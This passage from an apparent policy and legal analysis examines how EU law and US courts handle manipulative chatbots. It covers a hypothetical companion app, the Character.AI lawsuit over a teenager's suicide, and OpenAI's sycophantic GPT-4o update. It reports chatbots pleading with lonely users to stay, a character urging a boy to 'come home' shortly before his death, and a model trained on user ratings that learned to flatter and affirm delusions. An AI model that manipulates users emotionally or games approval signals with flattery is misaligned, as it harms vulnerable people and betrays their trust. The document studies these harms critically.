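The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour. During the negotiations, lawmakers widened it to cover systems that have that effect, whether or not it is intended. The effect must be substantial, and the guidelines describe material distortion as going beyond lawful persuasion.

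Under the guidelines, a regulator could assess impaired choice and a different decision, which look like the hardest conditions to prove, without establishing one person's state of mind or what they would have done without the chatbot. The regulator could examine the practice instead, much as Susser and colleagues proposed. The guidelines borrow from EU consumer law, under which a commercial practice need only be likely to influence an average consumer's decision. The law firm Freshfields also reads the guidelines as requiring only that the practice be capable of distorting behaviour, judged objectively from the circumstances and the information available. But the average consumer is a poor standard for judging a system that adapts its messages to each user, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

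**Significant harm.** The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether it is significant depends on its severity, context, scale and intensity, how vulnerable the affected people are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. The guidelines also include cumulative effects, and Recital 29 expressly covers harm that builds up over time, so eight months of small pressures can count together. The person harmed need not be the person manipulated, so harm to the bookkeeper's husband would also count.

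Small harms can add up to significant harm, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the effects on individuals must still be material and significant in each case. Separate payments could together meet that standard if a chatbot talked one person out of 50,000 euros over a year, but presumably not if it talked 50,000 people out of one euro each.

Finally, there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The guidelines analyse this requirement separately from their list of conditions, but the Future of Privacy Forum treats it as a fifth condition.

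The guidelines also describe what remains lawful. A system may appeal to people's emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information. The ban also excludes manipulation that does no significant harm. In one of the guidelines' examples, a music service detects a user's mood and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. Companies can strengthen their position by giving users more control, complying with other relevant laws and following industry standards.

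The bookkeeper's chatbot seems to have used lawful persuasion, since she knew it was a program and it told her nothing false. But it praised her plan every evening for six weeks regardless of the plan's merits, and a regulator could call that exploiting a psychological weakness.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too requires that the system have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But it does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, and it does not mention informed decisions. It is therefore easier to apply, though it covers a smaller group of people.

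The guidelines give examples for each ground: an AI toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges, a system that targets older people with deceptive offers, a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users' cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products, and an algorithm that finds people in poor postcodes and shows them advertisements for predatory loans. Under the guidelines, a risk that might be tolerable for adults is often unacceptable for children.

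Companies can exploit many kinds of weakness, such as grief, loneliness or a recent divorce. Article 5(1)(b) covers these only if they are linked to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. A regulator could still use Article 5(1)(a), which covers weaknesses of any kind, but would then have to prove that the AI system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.

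### Serious incidents

The Act also has a reporting duty, which depends on the term "serious incident". Article 3(49), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, defines this as any incident or malfunction involving an AI system that results, directly or indirectly, in one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
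- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's definition is narrower than the OECD's, mainly because the harm must be serious, but it still does not require a malfunction. Because it includes the word "indirectly", it could also include harm that results from a person's own decision, as when a chatbot convinces a patient to stop taking medication.

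It is unclear how much the definition covers. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the definition for this. The definition refers to health but does not specify mental health, so people could dispute whether it includes a severe psychological condition without physical injury. It also does not specify how many human decisions can come between the system and the harm before the connection is too remote.

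The Commission published draft guidance with a reporting template on 26 September 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists the guidance's stated aims as early warning, accountability, quick correction and public trust. Latham & Watkins (2025), another law firm, reported that the Commission would take comments until 7 November and expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version, so companies still have no settled official interpretation of either point.

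Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must notify the authorities in the country where the incident happened as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Providers of other systems have no such duty, however serious the harm. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty presumably applies to hardly anyone for now.

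### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Providers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. To show that they comply, they can follow a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drew up for the Commission.

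The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires providers to always assess four risks, as CSET notes: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

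That wording seems to have been written with election interference in mind. A chatbot that flatters ten million people about their individual plans reaches a large population, but nobody is directing it towards a goal, so it is doubtful whether the distortion is "strategic". A provider could test its model thoroughly for political persuasion without ever examining whether it encourages people to empty their pensions.

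The code's rules on incidents are more useful here. Providers that have signed the code agree to report serious incidents involving their models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Like the Act, the code covers harm that a model has directly or indirectly led to, and it expressly includes serious harm to mental health. The initial report is due within 15 days for harm to health and within 10 days for a death. These rules apply whether or not the product built on the model is high-risk.

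The weakness is that the reporting duty falls on the model's provider, which may have no direct contact with the people harmed. If a small company builds a companion app on somebody else's model, the small company receives the complaints and may hold the chat logs. The model's provider may hear of the case only if it reaches the newspapers.

### A companion chatbot, tier by tier

Suppose a 41-year-old translator in Ghent, who lives alone after a divorce, subscribes to a companion chatbot designed to sustain an emotional relationship with its user. A line at the top of every conversation says the companion is an AI, and he never doubts this. The software always works as its makers designed it. Whenever he signs off, it tells him how lonely it will be and asks him to stay a little longer. Over eight months he talks to it later and later into the night, stops seeing his friends and turns down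 work. In the ninth month he stops eating properly, and his sister takes him to a hospital, which admits him with severe depression.

Article 5(1)(a) is the rule most likely to apply. The bedtime pleas look like a manipulative technique because they exploit his attachment. The label does not excuse them if he could not resist them. If internal documents showed that the company had tested several farewell messages and kept the one that held users longest, it could hardly call the effect incidental.

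The decision is harder to identify because the translator made several hundred small choices, such as staying up another half hour or ignoring a friend's message, rather than one large one like signing a lease. An investigator would have to show that the chatbot impaired his ability to make those choices and that he would otherwise have chosen differently. The company would reply that he was already isolated and might have become depressed anyway. A psychiatric admission should count as significant psychological harm, and the Act allows for harm that builds up slowly, but the investigator would still have to show that the chatbot caused it.

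A regulator would probably do better to study many users than to focus on the translator. Because the ban covers harm that is reasonably likely, the regulator could compare users who received the pleading messages with users who did not, and show that the messages kept people awake and left vulnerable users worse off. The company may have those figures from its own tests, but the translator and his sister do not.

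Article 5(1)(b) would be simpler to use because it does not require proof of a manipulative technique, but being divorced and lonely is not a disability, and his age, 41, would not make him count as vulnerable. If he had a long history of serious depression, his lawyers could argue that it amounted to a disability, but they would still need to show that the system exploited it.

The high-risk tier almost certainly does not apply. When a member state asked whether self-help chatbots should count as high-risk, the European Commission answered that most of them fit none of the uses in Annex III, with one exception for chatbots that recognise emotions. The Bundesnetzagentur interprets emotion recognition in the Act as inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression. The companion might therefore be high-risk if it detected the translator's sadness from his voice, but it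 would not be if it inferred his sadness from what he typed. Medical device law could also cover a chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression, but this company markets its chatbot as a friend.

So his admission to hospital could well meet the definition of a serious incident, but the company would still have no duty to report it under Article 73, because that duty applies to a tier that doesn't include the product. If the app ran on one of the most advanced general-purpose models, the model's provider might have to report the case under the code of practice, assuming it found out.

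Article 50 does apply, and the company has complied with it. The translator knew from the first evening that the chatbot was an AI. The Commission's suggestion that disclosure may mitigate some of the risks of self-help chatbots, including their psychological impact, is optimistic, because the labelling experiments described earlier found that people remember a label and are still persuaded. *Ethical challenges of AI companions*, a policy brief from the Embassy of Good Science, makes the more basic point that people can become attached to something they know is an AI.

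### Enforcement so far

Nobody appears to have enforced Article 5(1)(a) yet. The ban was law for 18 months before the rules on enforcing it began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's announcement the next day mentioned no case under Article 5. The maximum penalty is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Which regulator would bring a case depends on how the product is built. According to that European Commission announcement, the AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the chatbot and the general-purpose model underneath, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities handle nearly everything else. The translator could use the AI Office's online complaint tool if his companion ran on its maker's own general-purpose model, but he would have to go to a Belgian authority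 if the maker had licensed a model from another company. In May 2026 member states were still designating these authorities, and the Commission acknowledged in its announcement that enforcement depends on whether they have enough resources.

According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and order companies to correct or reduce risks. Those powers matter more for manipulation than for most other harms, because the best evidence of manipulation is likely to be in a company's test results.

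### How the Commission looks for gaps

Every year the European Commission must review whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. For the first review, it examined 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitor, reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half were outside the Act or sufficiently covered by other EU law. About 30% deserved closer analysis, and roughly two thirds of those concerned the bans, while the rest concerned high-risk uses. The Commission admits that the records were brief and often lacked the detail needed to classify them.

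A more serious problem with the method is that a monitor built on news reports tends to miss harms like the one the translator suffered. The Commission nonetheless treated a lack of incidents as relevant evidence. One of its reasons for not listing AI systems that people use to teach themselves, for example, was that it had identified no incidents involving them. For companion chatbots, a lack of recorded incidents may be only weak evidence that they cause no harm.

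Some respondents to the Commission's consultation raised companion chatbots, and the Commission promised to monitor them closely. But it could not easily classify them as high-risk. It can add a use to Annex III by itself only if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Companionship does not obviously belong to any of these areas, and the Commission does not have to review the areas until August 2028.

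### Is the harm threshold too high?

The best reason for requiring significant harm is that Article 5 is a ban. A high-risk system can stay on the market if its provider manages the risks, but a prohibited one cannot. *Manipulation and the AI Act* is critical of the threshold but accepts this consequence, concluding that a chatbot that manipulated a man into significant harm over time should be banned outright. Without a threshold, the ban could also cover a fitness app that shames its users into running, or a charity's chatbot that makes people feel guilty about not giving. Other laws can deal with lesser manipulation. The Commission mentions EU consumer law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, as possible remedies for addictive and deceptive design.

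There was also little demand for change. Most of the member states in the Commission's discussions saw no need to amend the bans, and only slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to its public consultation proposed new ones. This is weak evidence of satisfaction with the bans, because the member states mainly argued that they had no experience of enforcement, and the Commission counted everyone who left the question unanswered as satisfied with the existing list.

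Critics mostly object that the conditions are too hard to prove. *Manipulation and the AI Act* predicts that significant harm will be especially hard to prove, and the Future of Privacy Forum calls the threshold high and some of the conditions highly subjective. For *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC and students at Sciences Po tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. They found the EU's laws promising on paper but of limited practical use against designs that make people dependent.

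The threshold also excludes much ordinary product design. AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (2026) counted 276 dark patterns, or design tricks that steer users against their own interests, in five of the most popular companion apps. To use Article 5 against any one of these patterns, a regulator would have to connect it to a significant harm. Most of them probably cause nothing worse than an unwanted subscription or a lost evening, and consumer law is a reasonable way to handle those. Article 5 is harder to apply when a product combines fifty such tricks and causes serious harm that no single trick explains. The guidelines' attention to cumulative effects should help if regulators are willing to judge the product as a whole.

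*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) instead criticises the Act for missing statements that are accurate but misleading. It overstates its case by describing the ban as limited to intentional, subliminal manipulation, when the text also covers other techniques and unintended effects. But the criticism is persuasive when applied to the guidelines, which protect transparent and accurate emotional appeals and excuse invented facts if the provider has warned users about them. The provider of a chatbot that flatters people without telling them anything false therefore has a good defence, though the flattery may do more harm than an occasional minor error, such as a wrong date.

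The Commission had concluded that Article 5(1)(a) and (b) did not cover apps that make fake nude images, since these apps do not manipulate their victims into doing anything. The Omnibus, which amends the Act, bans them using a different test. According to its recitals, a provider breaks the law if it sells a system intended to make such images, or if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against them. Nobody has to prove that a particular victim suffered significant harm, or what anyone would otherwise have decided.

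A similar test for manipulation would be much harder to write, because manipulation is harder to recognise on sight than a nude image. It might work for a few specific practices. For example, an inspector could say goodnight to a companion app a hundred times and count how many of its replies were pleas to stay.

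## The death of Sewell Setzer and the lawsuit against Character.AI

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued its two founders and Google, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. The United States had no federal counterpart to the EU's ban on manipulative AI, so she relied mainly on product liability and negligence, older law that courts more often apply to cars and machinery. The two sides settled before trial, and no court decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

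### What his mother alleged

Garcia's account appears in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the order in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her suit proceed. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss and had to assume that her allegations were true, so none of the following is a finding of fact.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. Google refused to release it to the public, citing the company's safety and fairness policies. The two left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which designed its characters to resemble people on a messaging app. The characters stuttered, wrote "uhm", displayed dots as if typing, and often insisted they were real. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

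Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and the conversations were romantic and sometimes sexual. The Daenerys character's messages included a request that he stay faithful to it. In his journal he wrote that he could not go a day without the character and felt he had fallen in love with it. He spent more time alone, left the school basketball team and did worse in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

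On 23 February 2024, Setzer's parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found the phone and wrote to the Daenerys character, promising to come home. The character asked him to come as soon as possible, and when he suggested coming right away, it urged him to. He died by suicide soon afterwards.

### Why no single message need break a rule

The character's last messages did not mention death. A moderator who read only those messages would have seen a character in a love story asking someone to come home. Recognising the danger required information that a filter checking one message at a time does not have: Sewell was fourteen, he had just spent five days without the character, and he had once told the character that he would keep living and trying to get back to it, even though the world was cruel.

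Most of the design features that Garcia complained about are also ordinary on their own. Many messaging apps show typing dots, and a chatbot playing a fictional queen should talk like one. The company could have approved each feature without considering how ten months of exposure to all of them would affect a teenager. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also described a chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Users of a companion chatbot generally want it to remember them, but memory also allows an attachment to deepen over months.

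However, some of the messages would have broken rules. Garcia alleged that characters made remarks about suicide and took part in sexual role-play with Sewell. Florida law makes it a crime to simulate sexual activity live online for someone under 16, and the court let a claim based on that law proceed because neither side had properly argued whether the role-play qualified. The case is therefore only partly an example of a system working as designed. As in the Belgian man's case, a better filter might have removed the worst messages without ending the attachment.

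### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict liability, American courts can hold the maker of a defective product liable for an injury without proof that anyone was careless. Strict liability covers products but not services, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. The version Florida follows gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define "product".

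Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products. They rejected claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and over *Dungeons & Dragons* publications. But a Florida trial court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. That claim concerned the app's design, not any idea it expressed.

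Judge Anne Conway applied the same distinction in Garcia's case. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and reporting mechanisms, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

The distinction works well for age checks, which do not depend on what a character writes, but less well for mannerisms. A character's stammering and declarations of love are both design choices and expression. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. The company could have replied at trial that almost any harmful conversation could be prevented by some design change, so her reasoning would leave very little protection for ideas.

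Under product liability law, a product can be defective even if it works exactly as its makers intended. A car with a badly placed fuel tank has a design defect because the design itself is too dangerous, whereas a manufacturing defect is one item's departure from its design. The old category of design defect fits harm without malfunction better than most of the newer incident taxonomies do.

Courts generally consider a design defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the suit a novel case on design defects in consumer AI. Conway did not have to apply either test because she was deciding only whether the claims could proceed.

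At trial, Garcia would probably have found it hard to prove that the mannerisms were a defect, since they are much of what customers want from such an app. It would have been easier to argue that the lack of age checks was a defect, because the company could have added them and still offered adults the same product. The company's later decision to bar minors from open-ended chat might also have helped her. American rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a later safety change to prove a defect, but allow them to use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

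Conway also let two claims against Google continue. One was that Google had supplied a component of a defective product, because it had allegedly contributed technology to the app and provided computing the app needed to run. The other was that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a dangerous product. To show the actual knowledge that this second claim requires, Garcia pointed to research by Google's employees on the dangers of its models. If either claim had succeeded at trial, other companies that supply technology for companion apps would have had reason to worry about how their customers use it.

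### Duty, causation and the act of suicide

A negligence claim requires a duty of care. In Florida, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell but argued that their control over the app was enough. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for that argument.

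The judge found a duty on another ground. Under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must reduce the risk or make sure sufficient precautions are taken against it. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew of the app's dangers, which was enough at this stage to support a duty based on their decision to release it.

Garcia would also have had to prove that a breach of that duty caused Sewell's death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, a later and independent act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the harm. They make exceptions, for example when the suicide was a foreseeable result of the conduct. Conway did not rule on whether Sewell's suicide broke the chain.

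Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations that represented Garcia, summarises her complaint as arguing that the suicide was the predictable result of months of manipulation by the app's characters. If the risk of suicide was the reason the company had a duty, it would be odd to excuse the company because a suicide then happened. This argument is persuasive, but it requires suicide itself to have been foreseeable, and Conway found only that Garcia had adequately alleged a foreseeable risk of harm, which is broader.

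The defence could have offered other explanations for the death. Sewell had a diagnosed mood disorder, his therapist had blamed social media, and he had just lost access to his phone. Garcia could have replied that the app had caused or worsened most of these problems, since she alleged that his decline began after he started using it. A jury would have had to choose between these accounts with little evidence about what he would have done without the app. A regulator would face the same difficulty with the translator in Ghent.

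Conway did discuss causation in relation to Garcia's claim that the company had failed to warn her. A plaintiff loses such a claim if she ignored a warning label or already knew the risks. The defendants argued that Garcia should have alleged that she habitually monitored her son's technology or read warnings. Conway disagreed, and held that it was enough for Garcia to say she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. This argument largely avoids the problem of Sewell's own choice because it depends on what his mother would have decided.

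Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for her own suffering, which alleged intentional infliction of emotional distress. One reason was that the conduct was directed at Sewell and his mother was not present. Conway also held that the conduct was not outrageous enough, noting that Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact. A chatbot cannot touch anyone, so that requirement would defeat nearly every similar claim.

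### Is the output protected speech?

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit. Since a chatbot is not a person and has no rights of its own, they relied on users' right to receive the characters' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a court had once allowed a beer seller to challenge a law that stopped young men from buying beer.

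The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared the characters to computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which the courts have protected. Conway wanted to know how they were similar. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and she thought the company had not explained why words put together by a language model do the same.

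Conway relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media moderation. Barrett wrote that when people write an algorithm to remove posts with a particular view, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. She doubted that this is also true when they leave the decision to a language model. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second case and said she was "not prepared" to hold that its output was speech at that stage. She did not hold that the output was unprotected, and the company could have raised the argument again.

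FIRE, an American free speech organisation, calls the judge's analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE has a good point about users. If people have a right to read something, it is not obvious why that right should disappear because a model wrote it. People at the company also chose how to train the model and what kind of characters to promote, and those choices look at least partly expressive.

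The case might have continued even if the court had treated the output as speech, because the claims about age checks and warnings concern what the company did more than what its characters wrote. Even those claims could raise free speech problems, since the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors.

### Settlement without precedent

A defendant usually has to wait until the end of a case to appeal a ruling like Conway's, and this case settled first. Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, dates the final settlement and dismissal to October.

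Conway's order is useful to other plaintiffs, but it does not bind other courts, and it decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed. The case therefore set no precedent on whether a chatbot's humanlike manner can be a design defect, whether a user's suicide breaks the chain of causation, or whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more suits but warned that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. Families have since brought similar suits against OpenAI.

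The lawsuits probably changed the product more than the law. Character.AI added pop-up messages that direct users to mental health resources. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its characters, limiting them to creating one-off stories or videos. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company calling these "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. The limits on minors addressed one of Garcia's main complaints, but they work only if the company can tell who is under 18.

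Kentucky also sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. Kentucky's attorney general named both founders as defendants and, as Jones reports, accused the company of using children's emotional disclosures to improve its model.

### Bankruptcy and the auction

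Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which lets it keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under a court's supervision. The company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*.

The company blamed its bankruptcy on high costs and on potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators. The costs were probably the larger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, so it would have been losing money even without the lawsuits.

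The auction was held in early December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the winner was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which is backed by the investment fund Octave Fund I. The company had opened the bidding at $10 million and will get the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' accounts and chats. Disney separately won a $20 million licence that covers some of the technology but not the app or the chats. Judge Brendan Shannon must still approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

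**Injury claims.** A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, and the people suing it become creditors. Injury claims are generally unsecured, so secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. The two winning bids total about $45 million in cash, less than the lowest estimate of the company's liabilities. Unless insurance covers their claims, injured users may receive only part of what they could have won in court. Bot Mutiny noted that the early filings it reviewed did not address how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits.

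Bankruptcy courts also normally set a deadline for claims. The deadline is a particular problem for claims about manipulation, because a family may not connect a child's illness with a chatbot until years later. Sewell's parents did not know that he had this kind of relationship with a chatbot until after he died.

**The buyer's liability.** The company wants to sell its assets free and clear of all claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If Shannon approves those terms, the buyer will probably not be liable for injuries that happened before the sale, though it would be responsible for what it does with the app afterwards. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports a possible exception: the buyer's opening bid included taking on "certain liabilities",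 which public reports do not specify.

A buyer can agree to take on injury claims. According to the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, when General Motors sold its business to a new company in 2009, the new company accepted liability for deaths and injuries involving its vehicles. The sale order protected it from other claims based on the old company's conduct. A carmaker has a commercial reason to make such a promise if it wants people to keep buying its cars. The buyer of a struggling chatbot app has less reason to, and nothing made public so far suggests it has.

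The bankruptcy does not ordinarily protect Google or the founders, so families can still try to sue them. Conway's rulings on Google may therefore now be the most useful part of her order for anyone with a similar claim. Her order did not settle whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders, because she allowed them to raise that objection again.

State regulators can usually continue to investigate a bankrupt company and ask a court to order changes, but they cannot collect money from it outside the bankruptcy. After the genetic testing company 23andMe went through Chapter 11, a bankruptcy court made California drop its monetary claims, according to Paul, Weiss' *Restructuring Debt Capital Solutions Group Bulletin* (2026). States may also struggle to pursue a buyer for conduct before the sale. White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State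 Data Privacy Suit* describes how the new General Motors used the bankruptcy sale order against a lawsuit that Texas brought 15 years after the sale.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia have objected to the Character.AI sale, mostly because it includes users' chats. The data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. The states want the court to exclude at least the children's conversations, and they argue that nobody can transfer the app without the safeguards state law requires.

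Hong reports that the data also includes internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. These scores, together with the chats, may be the best evidence of how many other users were in danger and what the company knew about them. Deleting the chats would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence that other families need. A court could instead keep a sealed copy for litigation and exclude the data from the sale.

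### How the databases record the death

At least one of the three main incident databases includes Sewell's death, since it is among the child incidents that Jiao and colleagues drew from them. Jones cites a record of a separate Character.AI incident, number 900 in MIT's repository, in which chatbots allegedly groomed users who were posing as minors. A search for predatory behaviour by the company's chatbots could therefore return that record but not Sewell's death.

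Sewell's death is on record and fits a category in design-defect law, though no court decided whether the app was defective. Conway accepted that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty to prevent such harm, but nobody appears to have had a duty to report it. The company answered for the death only through a settlement. Because it is bankrupt, it may be unable to pay other families, and its buyer may have no obligation to pay them.

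## ChatGPT's sycophantic update and the lawsuits over delusion and suicide

OpenAI designed ChatGPT as a general assistant for answering questions and helping with work, not as a companion like Character Technologies' characters. But families and state governments now accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions and encouraging suicide. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame its sycophancy, the same problem that had led OpenAI to withdraw an update in April 2025.

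### How approval turns into flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chat models. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model replies to prompts, the company scores the replies with reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it.

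Models learn flattery mainly from that last signal. People can tell immediately whether a reply is pleasant, but often can't yet tell whether it is right. The bookkeeper could have rated the chatbot's praise for her pottery studio on the evening she read it, more than a year before the studio closed. A model trained on such ratings can raise its score by giving better or more agreeable advice, and the score doesn't show which it did. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them.

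Training can also exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose people prefer the more flattering of two replies 55% of the time. A model trained only to maximize its average score would, if the training went far enough, flatter them every time, even if nobody at the company intended it.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

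A small increase in the weight given to user feedback might be enough to make a model favor flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the frank reply at 0.4 and the flattering one at 0.9. If the user ratings count for 30% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64.

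The update passed nearly every test. It generally did well on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked replies on subjects such as suicide. No test required for release measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

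Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers had been told to look at tone and style but not explicitly told to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and users' approval in the A/B test, and it launched the update. The A/B test was a poor way to decide, because a model that has learned to please users will do well on a measure of user approval.

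The problem was obvious within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea and that users complained it was supporting outright delusions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

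OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it admitted that it had overruled its testers' concerns, and listed validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the model's unintended effects. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

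### Failure or successful optimisation?

The update was a system failure by OpenAI's written rules, because the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. The DeepLearning.AI article takes roughly this view and blames lapses in quality control. But the training itself worked, because the model earned higher scores for replies that people liked and produced more of them. The mistake was in the scoring, which people at OpenAI had chosen.

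The category of harm depends on whether the model's behavior counts as a malfunction. In Hoffmann's scheme, a departure from the Model Spec is an AI failure, while harm from a model that did what its training rewarded looks more like integration harm. An annotator using the GMF taxonomy could record a faulty specification. The distinction is largely irrelevant under the EU AI Act, since a serious incident need not involve a malfunction.

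"Failure" seems the better label for the April update, because OpenAI had published a standard, missed it and withdrew the product. But the label then depends on what a company has promised. The developer of the bookkeeper's chatbot had specified warm encouragement, so the same replies would not be a failure by that test. A company could reduce its count of failures by publishing a less demanding standard.

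The label also makes the version OpenAI restored look sound. OpenAI called that version "more balanced", but it could still have been sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found that leading models generally affirm users far more than people do. A database could easily record the few days of extreme flattery but miss the ordinary level that affects people all year.

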